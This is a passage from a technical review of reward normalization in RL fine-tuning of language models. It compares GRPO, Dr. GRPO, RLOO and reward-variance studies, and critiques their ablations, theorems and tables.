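However, the paper's comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO does not support removing the division. The table shows peak success rates for a 3-billion-parameter model without the filter.

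| Task | Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Graded game score | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake, navigation on slippery ice | 1 or 0 | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| MetaMathQA, mathematics with retries | Smaller for later attempts | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Countdown, arithmetic puzzles | 1 or 0 | 95.7% | 96.5% |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO perform about equally except on FrozenLake, where GRPO does much better. Reward scale may explain part of that gap. Rewards of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.5 at most, so removing the division by standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, at least halves the advantages. If the KL and entropy coefficients stayed the same, those terms became at least twice as strong relative to the reward. Dr. GRPO as originally proposed also averages the loss over tokens differently, which could contribute to the gap.

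The filter raised success by an average of 2.4 points across the four tasks under GRPO and by 0.8 under Dr. GRPO. (The paper reports 3.7 for GRPO, but its four per-task figures average 2.4.) The larger benefit under GRPO is consistent with the division amplifying noise on low-variance prompts, but the effect varied too much between tasks for a firm conclusion. On FrozenLake, the filter lowered GRPO's success by 3 points.

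Graded rewards are a harder test for the division, because small differences between them may mean little. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) train models on writing, instruction following and decision support. Their reward is a weighted average of three parts. For the first, a language model marks the answer against criteria written for the prompt, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. The second is a judge's overall mark out of 10, divided by 10. The third is the share of explicit constraints, such as length limits, that a program finds satisfied.

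They train with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer, and they don't divide by the standard deviation. Their ablation supported this choice, which also fits the noise argument. Two good answers might differ by only 0.02 on such a scale, which is easily within a judge's inconsistency, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn that difference into a full-sized advantage.

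Without this division, the scale problem returns when the reward changes. Weng and colleagues compared their reward with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preferences, keeping all other settings fixed. Average performance on three benchmarks rose by 9.6 points with their reward and by 3.9 with Skywork's. Their reward's scores lie between 0 and 1, while Skywork's have no fixed range, so the two rewards were on different scales during training, which would change the relative strength of any separate KL penalty.

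### The curvature argument for dividing

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set a suitable step size for each prompt. A gradient gives the best direction only for a small step. A step overshoots sooner when the objective curves more sharply, so a standard optimization rule makes step size inversely proportional to curvature. If prompts with a small reward spread also have low curvature, dividing by the spread gives them appropriately longer steps.

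Their proof assumes that each problem has exactly one correct answer, which earns 1 while all others earn 0. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(h·θ), where h is a fixed list of features and θ is the parameters. Under these assumptions, a lemma bounds the curvature:

$$\|\nabla^2 J_x(\theta)\|\le 4H^2\,p(1-p),$$

where p is the probability of the correct answer and H measures the size of the features. Read literally, the lemma would justify dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), and not by its square root. But a step has to be safe along its whole length, and the curvature can rise along the way. A further lemma therefore bounds the curvature in a small region around the current policy by a multiple of the standard deviation, which matches GRPO's division.

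Part of the argument extends to learned reward models. For the same kind of policy and any scores r, the curvature is

$$\nabla^2J_x=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-J_x)(h-\bar h)(h-\bar h)^{\top}\big],$$

where h̄ is the average of the features over the policy's answers. If no answer's features are longer than L, this is at most 4L²σ(x). So a small spread of scores guarantees low curvature at the current policy, whatever the reward model's units. This supports the division as a choice of step size. It does not show that every prompt deserves a step of that size, because low curvature makes a long step safe even when the scores on that prompt are mostly noise.

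Ge and colleagues then prove that their guarantee for GRPO converges faster than their guarantee for training without the division if the average standard deviation across prompts and steps is below 0.4. A single problem's standard deviation is below 0.4 if the policy solves it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The proof also requires that an update on one prompt does not affect any other. In practice, gradients from different prompts were nearly independent early in training but less so later. Because the proof compares two upper bounds, it does not show that GRPO itself converges faster.

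The experiments used rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty. At 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation between a prompt's reward variance and an estimate of its curvature was 0.41. The researchers compared three versions of training, all of which subtracted the prompt's mean reward, and ran each with three seeds. The table shows final accuracy ± the standard deviation across seeds.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
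|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's own standard deviation | 97.2% ± 0.4 | 87.1% ± 1.2 | 58.3% ± 0.9 |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 96.1% ± 0.5 | 85.3% ± 1.3 | 55.7% ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1% ± 0.6 | 84.2% ± 1.5 | 54.1% ± 1.3 |

Dividing by the prompt's own standard deviation gave the best result in every column. The three versions performed similarly for the first 100 steps, when most problems that produced a gradient were about equally difficult. Their performance diverged over the next 200 steps, as the difficulty of those problems became more varied.

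At 7 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared on a set of problems of which the model could already solve 68%. Final accuracy was 85.9% with the prompt's own standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch-wide one and 86.1% with no division, each ± 0.6. The condition for a faster guarantee held for almost all of the 7-billion-parameter run in which the researchers checked it, so it does not predict when the division will help. The researchers suggest that too few unsolved problems remained, and that these were too similar for reweighting to matter. A run on harder problems fits this explanation, but it used only one seed. In that run, the prompt's own standard deviation finished about 2 points ahead of the batch-wide one and 6 points ahead of no division on AMC competition problems.

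The best method in the 7-billion-parameter comparison, at 87.1%, was the paper's own IS-GRPO. It samples prompts in proportion to an estimate of σ(x) and then divides by σ(x) as usual. On average the two factors cancel:

$$\sum_x \sigma(x)\,\frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma(x)}=\sum_x\nabla J_x.$$

IS-GRPO therefore follows the original objective, without difficulty bias. The researchers attribute its lead mostly to spending fewer samples on problems the model already solves, so the result is not evidence that GRPO's reweighting helps.

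### Changing the reward scale under two normalizations

Liu and colleagues varied the reward scale and compared group normalization, batch normalization and no normalization. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, and tested the models on six benchmarks. Each training step used 128 problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. By default, correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0.

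Group normalization gave the steadiest training and the highest final accuracy at both model sizes, while training with batch normalization often collapsed. These results are weak evidence about the effect of the divisor, because the batch version also subtracts the batch's mean instead of the prompt's, which leaves differences between prompts in the advantages as noise.

When the researchers changed the rewards to 1 and −1, batch normalization recovered and improved the policy substantially, while group normalization worked at both scales. The researchers conclude that normalization is sensitive to reward scale, and suggest that a larger scale changes the standard deviation and therefore how strongly the rewards are normalized.

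Their own formula for batch normalization rules this out. Without a KL penalty, switching between these two schemes leaves the advantages unchanged, as in the basic version of REINFORCE++, because the standard deviation doubles along with every difference from the mean. The two runs should therefore have differed only by chance.

Something outside the formula must have caused the difference. The paper describes these runs as PPO with a value network, whose predictions would depend on the reward scale if they were used to compute the advantages. Giving unfinished answers the same fixed score in both schemes would also break the equivalence. The difference could also be due to chance, since the published settings list only one random seed. Until the cause is known, the experiment is better evidence that a training system can depend on reward scale in unexpected ways than that batch normalization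 needs large rewards.

Another experiment removed the division by the standard deviation from the batch version. On easy problems, almost all the answers soon became correct, the standard deviation fell, and removing the division made training steadier and improved accuracy. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high, and removing the division changed little. This shows that dividing by a shrinking standard deviation can destabilize training, but the experiment used the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each prompt.

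In the most relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues subtracted the prompt's mean in every run and changed only the divisor. Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the prompt's own, on easy and hard problems and at both model sizes. They attribute this to smaller gradients that prevent excessive updates. But Adam cancels most of a constant difference in gradient size, so a likelier explanation is that a shared divisor preserves the original weighting of the prompts within each batch. The researchers then combined the prompt's mean and the batch's standard deviation with a loss that weights every token equally, and called the result Lite PPO. It outperformed GRPO and a more elaborate method called DAPO, but the change to the loss may account for some of that lead.

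### Why the ablations disagree

Mistral also compared these divisors while developing its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy or in how fast answers grew longer, whether rewards were divided by the prompt's own standard deviation, by that of a minibatch or not at all. Mistral chose the minibatch version, which closely resembles the hybrid in the study by Liu and colleagues because it first subtracts each prompt's mean. The table compares results for the prompt's own divisor with those for a shared one.

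| Study | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5B | 1 or 0 | Own divisor ahead by 1.1 to 2.6 points |
| Ge and colleagues, 7B, mostly solved problems | 1 or 0 | No distinguishable difference |
| Ge and colleagues, 7B, harder problems, one seed | 1 or 0 | Own divisor ahead by about 2 points |
| Liu and colleagues, 4B and 8B | 1 or 0 | Shared divisor ahead |
| *Magistral* | Automatic checks, with small bonuses and penalties | No significant difference |

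The disagreement is less surprising because the choice can make little difference when rewards are 1 or 0. With eight answers per problem, as in the first four rows, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation can change the relative weight of two problems by at most a factor of 1.5. An effect that small could easily depend on the model, the mixture of problems or the seed. Ge and colleagues' results at 1.5 billion parameters are the most carefully measured, because they include the variation between seeds.

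None of the studies in the table used a reward model trained on preferences. The closest evidence is the chat experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which REINFORCE++ matched GRPO, but those methods also differed in the baseline and in where they applied the KL penalty. The spread of learned scores can vary between prompts by far more than a factor of 1.5, so divisors that perform equally well in mathematics may not do so in RLHF. The studies in the table also trained without a KL penalty, so they did not test what happens when β·σ(x) varies from prompt to prompt.

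### Weighted sums of several rewards

Developers often combine several rewards, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. If the total is a sum with weights w_k, group normalization gives

$$A_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{total}}(x)}\sum_k w_k\big(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k\big).$$

The divisor applies to the total reward, so it doesn't change the balance between the individual rewards. Each reward's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 on a prompt and safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, equal weights give helpfulness twenty times the influence of safety.

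Normalizing each reward before summing removes this dependence on units, but the result depends on which standard deviation the code uses. Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and safety scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so the most helpful answer is also the least safe. The table shows the advantages when both rewards have equal weight. The middle row assumes batch-wide standard deviations of 2 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety.

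| Method | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then divide by the total's standard deviation on the prompt | −0.96 | −0.46 | 0.05 | 1.37 |
| Divide each reward by its batch-wide standard deviation, then add | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Divide each reward by its standard deviation on the prompt, then add | −0.43 | 0.04 | 0.50 | −0.11 |

With the same nominal weights throughout, training most encourages the helpful but unsafe answer in the first two rows. In the last row, it slightly discourages that answer and favours the third answer. Ge and colleagues mention Constrained GRPO, which standardizes the reward and the penalty for breaking a constraint separately so that normalization does not distort the intended trade-off. This gives the weights a clear meaning in standard deviations, but a reward that barely varies on a prompt then has as much influence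 there as one that varies widely.

Rewards with the same range can still have different spreads. Weng and colleagues put all three parts of their reward on a scale from 0 to 1 so that the judge's overall mark would not dominate. But if a prompt has one constraint and half of the answers satisfy it, the program's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If most of the judge's scores fall between 7 and 9 out of 10, their standard deviation on the 0 to 1 scale is about 0.1. At equal weights, the constraint would then have about five times the influence of the judge.

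Dividing by the prompt's own standard deviation can also make a minor reward temporarily dominant. Magistral gives an answer 0.1 for following the required format, another 0.9 if it is also correct, and a further 0.1 for keeping to the user's language. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are well formatted but wrong, and four of them keep to the user's language. Those four score 0.2 and the rest score 0.1, so their advantages after group normalization are 0.94 and −0.94. A problem with four correct and four wrong answers, all well formatted and in the right language, gives the same advantages. With a shared divisor, the advantages from the language bonus would be one ninth the size of those from correctness, in line with the nominal weights.

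## The reward variance experiments and their choice of normalization

Group normalization treats the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores as only a choice of unit. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the size matters, because a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still be a poor teacher if it barely separates the answers the policy tends to write. They measure this separation by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over a policy's answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Multiplying every score by c multiplies this variance by c², so their argument depends on how they put different reward models on one scale.

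### Why low variance slows training

The main theorem gives a minimum for the training time t_γ that the average reward needs to rise by an amount γ:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{1/3}}.$$

The factor C depends on γ, β, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time. The bound holds for both the reward model's own score and the true quality of the answers.

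If all the likely answers score about the same, moving probability between them hardly changes the average score, so the gradient is small. The proof also shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

The theorem describes a trend and can't be used to predict how long a run will take. C contains the factor 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum answer length. At the 512 tokens used in the experiments, this factor is about one two-millionth. The theorem also assumes plain gradient ascent with exact gradients and tiny steps. In that setting, without a KL penalty, multiplying the scores by c divides the training time by c. The theorem therefore applies both when a reward model separates answers poorly and when its scores are in small units. Razin and colleagues fix the unit in the theory by assuming that all scores lie between −1 and 1. In their experiments,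 they fix it with a standard deviation instead, and they train with Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor.

Another theorem states that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. It assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. For any such starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes true quality rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost entirely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly, provided β is small. In the proof, the slow model orders its scores correctly but keeps them within an interval of width 1/T, and the time needed to raise true quality grows in proportion to T. The fast model gives the top score to one very good answer and ranks most of the others backwards.

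In this simplest version, the slow model's only defect is its scale. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model can also have low variance because it gives a high score to an answer that the starting policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to everything else. The same reward model has high variance for a policy that does write the answer. They use this to prove that different starting policies can need different reward models.

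The researchers still think accuracy matters, because more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit and the theorem concerns short training runs. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. That method uses only the order of the scores, so their units cannot affect which answer it keeps.

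### The main experiment

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, in place of human judgement and called its score the ground truth. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained five reward models, each starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia model, on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The policy had written both answers for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

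They also trained on ArmoRM's own scores, and on a version that multiplied those scores by 0.001 for half of the training prompts. This version ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order, so it is perfectly accurate, but on half of the prompts its scores barely differ between responses.

Every run used RLOO with two answers per prompt, so an answer's advantage was its score minus the other answer's score. Each reward function had three runs, all using Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.05. Before training, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each reward function's 5,000 scores, then used these two constants to standardize its scores throughout training. The table shows the variances after standardization.

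| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, half the prompts multiplied by 0.001 | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

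The low-variance version raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the trained models.

The next table shows how well each property of a reward function predicted the gain after one epoch, which covered half of the 8,284 training prompts. Pearson correlations measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman correlations compare only their rankings.

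| Property | Gain in the training reward, Pearson / Spearman | Gain in the ground truth, Pearson / Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.834 / 0.714 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 / 0.143 | −0.283 / 0.200 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 / −0.943 | −0.507 / −0.543 |
| Accuracy on both | −0.870 / −0.486 | −0.397 / 0.200 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy on both | 0.676 / 0.886 | 0.940 / 0.828 |

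These correlations rest on only six reward functions. The published rank correlations match a calculation that includes the five trained models and the low-variance version but not the ground truth. With six items, a rank correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even the 0.714 and 0.828 for the ground-truth gain could be due to chance.

Comparing the five trained models doesn't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy either, because they rank in the same order by reward variance and by accuracy on the policy's answers. The finding that variance predicted success while accuracy did not therefore depends on a single artificial case, the low-variance version.

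In a variant with a Pythia-1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers, variance and accuracy did rank the five trained reward models differently. The variances ranged from 0.685 to 0.755, and their rank correlation with the ground-truth gain was only 0.086. Razin and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the narrow range of variances, which is reasonable, but it leaves the main finding without independent support from trained models. When they used a different public reward model as the ground truth, accuracy on the policy's answers had a higher rank correlation with the ground-truth gain (0.771) than variance did (0.600).

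### What the reported variances measure

Standardization sets the variance of the 5,000 pooled scores to 1, so the average variance within prompts is roughly the within-prompt share of the total. About 37% of the original variance lay between prompts for the model with an average of 0.630, and about 69% for the model with an average of 0.314.

Prompt offsets can change this share without changing any comparison between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model with a reported variance of 0.630 had an unrelated offset added to its scores for each prompt, and the offsets had a variance of 1. The total variance would double, so the reported variance would fall to 0.315, almost exactly that of the model trained without policy-written answers. RLOO subtracts the offsets before the policy update, so their only lasting effect is to make the normalization divisor 1.41 times larger, which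 makes the KL penalty 41% stronger relative to the score gaps.

The training recipe may have produced a difference of this kind. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models with the penalty that pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, at a weight of 0.01. For the model trained only on policy-written pairs, the penalty acted on the same kind of answers later used to measure variance. For the model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs, it acted on other answers, so it constrained the offsets on the policy's own answers less. Part of the fall from 0.630 to 0.314 could come from these less constrained offsets rather than from poorer separation. The raw within-prompt and between-prompt variances would show whether it does.

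Part of the correlation with the training reward also comes from the units. If two policies each improve by one within-prompt standard deviation, the gain is 0.79 for the reward model with a variance of 0.630 and 0.33 for the one with a variance of 0.111. The ground-truth gain avoids this problem because it has the same units in every run.

### The rerun with a within-prompt divisor

Razin and colleagues normalize rewards so that variance will measure separation "and not merely the scale of rewards". They report that varying the learning rate or β had no noticeable effect on the trends, although a very high β or a very small learning rate made progress extremely slow. In preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the trends either.

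They also repeated one set of runs, with a Pythia-1B policy, dividing rewards by the square root of the average within-prompt variance instead. This gives every reward function an average within-prompt variance of 1, so "reward variance" in the table still means the value under the original normalization.

| Correlation (Pearson / Spearman) | Pooled divisor | Within-prompt divisor |
|---|---|---|
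| Variance and gain in the training reward | 0.941 / 0.943 | 0.936 / 0.943 |
| Variance and gain in the ground truth | 0.409 / 0.428 | 0.279 / 0.314 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers and gain in the ground truth | 0.290 / 0.028 | 0.416 / 0.543 |
| Accuracy on both kinds of answers and gain in the ground truth | 0.125 / 0.143 | 0.248 / 0.600 |
| Average of variance and accuracy, and gain in the ground truth | 0.892 / 0.828 | 0.808 / 0.714 |

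The researchers conclude that the relationship between variance and optimization persists, which is true for the training reward. For the ground truth, variance was already a weak predictor and became weaker, while accuracy became a stronger one. With six reward functions, a few changes in rank could produce these shifts, so the rerun does not show that accuracy matters more.

The rerun is good evidence that the trends did not come from one badly chosen constant per reward model. But a constant is the factor least likely to matter here, because Adam cancels most of its effect and the rest acts through β, and these short runs were not very sensitive to β. The new divisor also did not change the differences in spread between prompts that define the low-variance version.

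### The low-variance version

The points below are deductions from the published set-up, not results that Razin and colleagues report.

If the researchers had multiplied the ground truth reward by 0.001 on every prompt, standardization would have completely undone the change. The reduction remains only because it applies to some of the prompts, while standardization divides the rewards on all prompts by the same number.

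Its reported variance of 0.111 comes partly from where the ground truth's zero happens to lie. Assume that the two halves of the prompts are otherwise alike. Flattening one half cuts the average within-prompt variance from 0.256 to 0.128 in the ground truth's units. If the ground-truth scores averaged zero, the total variance would also halve, and the reported reward variance would still be 0.256. But multiplying by 0.001 moves the flattened scores almost exactly to zero. If the other scores average μ standard deviations away from zero, the difference between the two halves adds to the divisor:

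$$\frac{0.128}{0.5+0.25\,\mu^2}=0.111\quad\text{when}\quad\mu\approx1.6.$$

A ground truth with the same gaps but a mean of zero would therefore have given a "low-variance" version with exactly the same variance as the original. This reward function provides almost no training signal on half of the prompts, and average reward variance does not capture that flaw.

On the other half it is nearly identical to the ground truth, with score gaps 93% as wide, so the run resembles training on the ground truth with half the prompts missing. If noise dominates the gradients, which is likely with two answers per prompt, removing half the informative prompts halves the signal and reduces the noise by a factor of 1.41. Adam would then make progress at about 71% of the usual speed. Training on the ground truth with only half the prompts would be a simple control for this.

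The factor of 0.001 also makes the KL penalty a thousand times stronger relative to the score gaps. The typical within-prompt standard deviation is about 0.47 on the untouched prompts and 0.00047 on the flattened ones, so the effective KL coefficient rises from 0.11 to 106. For a prompt with two equally likely answers and a typical spread, the best policy gives the better answer almost every time if the prompt is untouched, but only 50.5% of the time if it is flattened, however long training lasts. The theorem is about training speed, but the scaling also changes which policy is optimal. In runs this short, the missing gradient probably matters more than the stronger penalty.

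Group normalization would undo most of this. With two answers per prompt, GRPO's advantages depend only on which answer scores higher, so the low-variance version and the ground truth would give identical advantages on every prompt. Implementations often add a small constant to the divisor, but with a constant of 0.0001, the advantages on flattened prompts would still be about 82% of full size. Changing the percentage of flattened prompts and the flattening factor did not significantly alter the trends in the paper, but those checks all used RLOO and a single divisor.

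Scaling up the rewards would work less well for a real reward model with tightly clustered scores. Ground-truth rewards divided by a thousand contain no errors, so enlarging them restores a perfect signal, but small differences between a real model's scores may be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this point about GRPO. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of chat answers. Razin and colleagues give a different reason to be cautious about multiplying all rewards by a constant. When reward variance is low, the true gradient is so small that sampling noise may dominate its estimate, and larger rewards would amplify that noise too.

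### Trained reward models against the ground truth

The early lead of trained reward models over the ground truth is harder to attribute to units, because nobody had altered the ground truth's scores. It is better evidence that something besides ranking accuracy affects learning, though it doesn't clearly show that this other factor is variance.

A first-order approximation, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use for a different purpose, helps to test this. Early in training, the average of any quantity f rises in proportion to its covariance with the reward among answers to the same prompt:

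$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\;\approx\;\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,r)\big],$$

where κ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. If f is the ground-truth reward, the covariance is the correlation between the two rewards times both of their standard deviations. The widest trained model has a within-prompt standard deviation of 0.79, against 0.51 for the ground truth. It would therefore need a correlation of at least 0.64 with the ground truth to beat it. Its accuracy of 66% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.48 if the scores are normally distributed. By this rough calculation, its wider spread should not have been enough.

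Unlike ArmoRM, the trained reward models began as copies of the policy, which gave them another advantage. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, identifies shared ancestry between policy and reward model as an important factor in how well a reward model performs in RLHF. A reward built from the policy's internal features may be easier for that policy to learn, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of reward variance.

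The result also depends on whether policies are compared after an equal number of epochs or at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. The trained reward models do better when the number of epochs is equal, early in training. But policies trained with the perfectly accurate reward functions had moved less far from the starting policy at any given level of ground-truth reward, so a comparison at equal KL divergence would favour the accurate functions.

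### Results with public reward models

Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train six policies for two epochs, with the same kind of normalization. These models are a fairer test than the low-variance version because they weren't built to demonstrate an effect. The researchers repeated the training with GRPO for three of the policies. The paper has no other GRPO runs, so the low-variance version was never tested with GRPO. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.003 to 0.017 with RLOO and 0.002 to 0.029 with GRPO.

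| Policy | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score on the original RewardBench* | *88.4* | *90.9* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, RLOO | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned, RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned, RLOO | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
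| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned, GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

The best reward model changed with the policy, as the theory allows. RM-Tulu was clearly best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, while GRM-Llama had the highest average for four of the six policies. The differences for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are too small to interpret.

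RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most every time, yet its ground-truth gain was the lowest for four of the six policies under RLOO. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own answers. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward model needs both accuracy and variance, and the data support that better than the claim that variance alone is enough.

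The GRPO runs also cast some doubt on the link between variance and speed. If they kept two answers per prompt, as the description of an otherwise identical set-up implies, the size of a score gap could affect them only through the KL penalty. RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest rise in its own score for all three policies. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, that rise was twice the rise under GRM-Gemma, or 1.8 times when each is measured in within-prompt standard deviations. RM-Gemma-2B's score is apparently easy to raise for some reason other than the size of its gaps. RM-Tulu's lead with the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B disappeared under GRPO, although the four GRPO results for that policy are too close to rank.

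### Later tests of reward variance

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) turns the finding into a training method. Within each group of answers, it replaces the scores with ones that have the largest possible variance but the same mean and ranking. The method runs inside GRPO, where stretching the scores without changing their relative spacing would have no effect. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the allowed range is 0 to 10, and ties are acceptable. The scores with the most variance are 0, 0, 2 and 10. The variance rises from 4.7 to 22.7, but the best answer's advantage rises only from 1.39 to 1.47. Any benefit would have to come from the new spacing, which in this example erases the difference between the two worst answers.

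In 2026, Shang and colleagues from the same group returned to the question with 13 public reward models and four policies. They used RLOO with four answers per prompt and β = 0.01, and standardized the rewards within each training batch. Neither ordinary accuracy nor their improved versions of it correlated above 0.4 with the ground-truth gain, and accuracy on the pairs in *RewardBench 2* correlated negatively with it. InternLM2-1.8B, a reward model with 83% accuracy, lowered the ground-truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.95, while most of the others raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. The same reward model raised the ground-truth reward of the 3-billion-parameter version of that policy by 0.22. These results strengthen the case that accuracy is not enough and that the policy matters, but the researchers did not test variance as a predictor.

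The theory in that later work limits what variance can explain. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer it already writes often. In one simulation, the best answer scores 1 and starts with a probability of 5%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and starts at 50%, and the rest score −1. The policy first settles on the mediocre answer and stalls. If the mediocre answer also scores −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. These scores and probabilities imply a starting reward variance of 0.82 in the slow case and 0.19 in the fast one. The policy learned faster with the lower variance because only the best answer scored above the rest.

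Wang and colleagues, who are independent of the original group, ran the most direct check on variance as a predictor. They edited a reward model to place more or less value on features such as headers and lists, then trained policies with RLOO at β = 0.005. They compared each run with one that used a placebo, a retrained copy without the edits. The within-prompt spread of six edited models ranged from 0.97 to 1.56 times the placebo's. The variance of the change in reward predicted how much further each policy would drift than the placebo policy, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

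They then repeated the experiment from three of the six starting policies, after rescaling each edited reward model so that all had the same reward spread at the start. The correlation fell to −0.09, and they concluded that variance had been "confounded with reward spread". The growth in answer length also stopped tracking the spread. Wang and colleagues describe a wider spread as a larger effective learning rate under RLOO. If they used Adam, as is usual, a wider spread more likely acts by weakening the effective KL penalty.

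Their covariance-based forecasts held up better after the rescaling, explaining 66% of the changes in the policies' behaviour, compared with 82% before. How a reward model separates answers therefore still mattered once the overall spread was equal. The analysis of variance was exploratory, covers only six reward models, and concerns drift rather than quality, so it does not overturn the result of Razin and colleagues. Still, its variance measure predicted the outcome of training very well until the researchers equalized the units.

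## How published reward model comparisons treated scale

Wang and colleagues rescaled their edited reward models to a common spread before comparing the policies trained on them. Most studies that compare reward models this way don't report a similar step. The table covers five studies, two of which are from 2024 and now mainly of historical interest.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model against each of four reward models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues tested their regularized reward models against plain ones. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models, five of which were mismatched with the policy, meaning they came from a different base model or were trained on different prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can pick the answer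 that suits a particular user, used six public reward models.

| | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Hou and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | *RewardBench 2* | *Personalized RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO and GRPO | RLOO | PPO | PPO |
| Score normalization | None; advantages whitened | Each prompt's mean and standard deviation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
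| β | 0.05 for 13B reward models, 0.0325 for 70B | Not reported | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | Constant, value not reported | 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ in two experiments | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Not reported |
| Tuned per reward model | β, by reward model size | Not reported | No | Mismatched models also run at β = 0.0325; best checkpoint of every run | Not reported |
| Final KL for each reward model | Not reported | Not reported | Plotted in one experiment | Not reported | Not reported |
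| Policy training seeds | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
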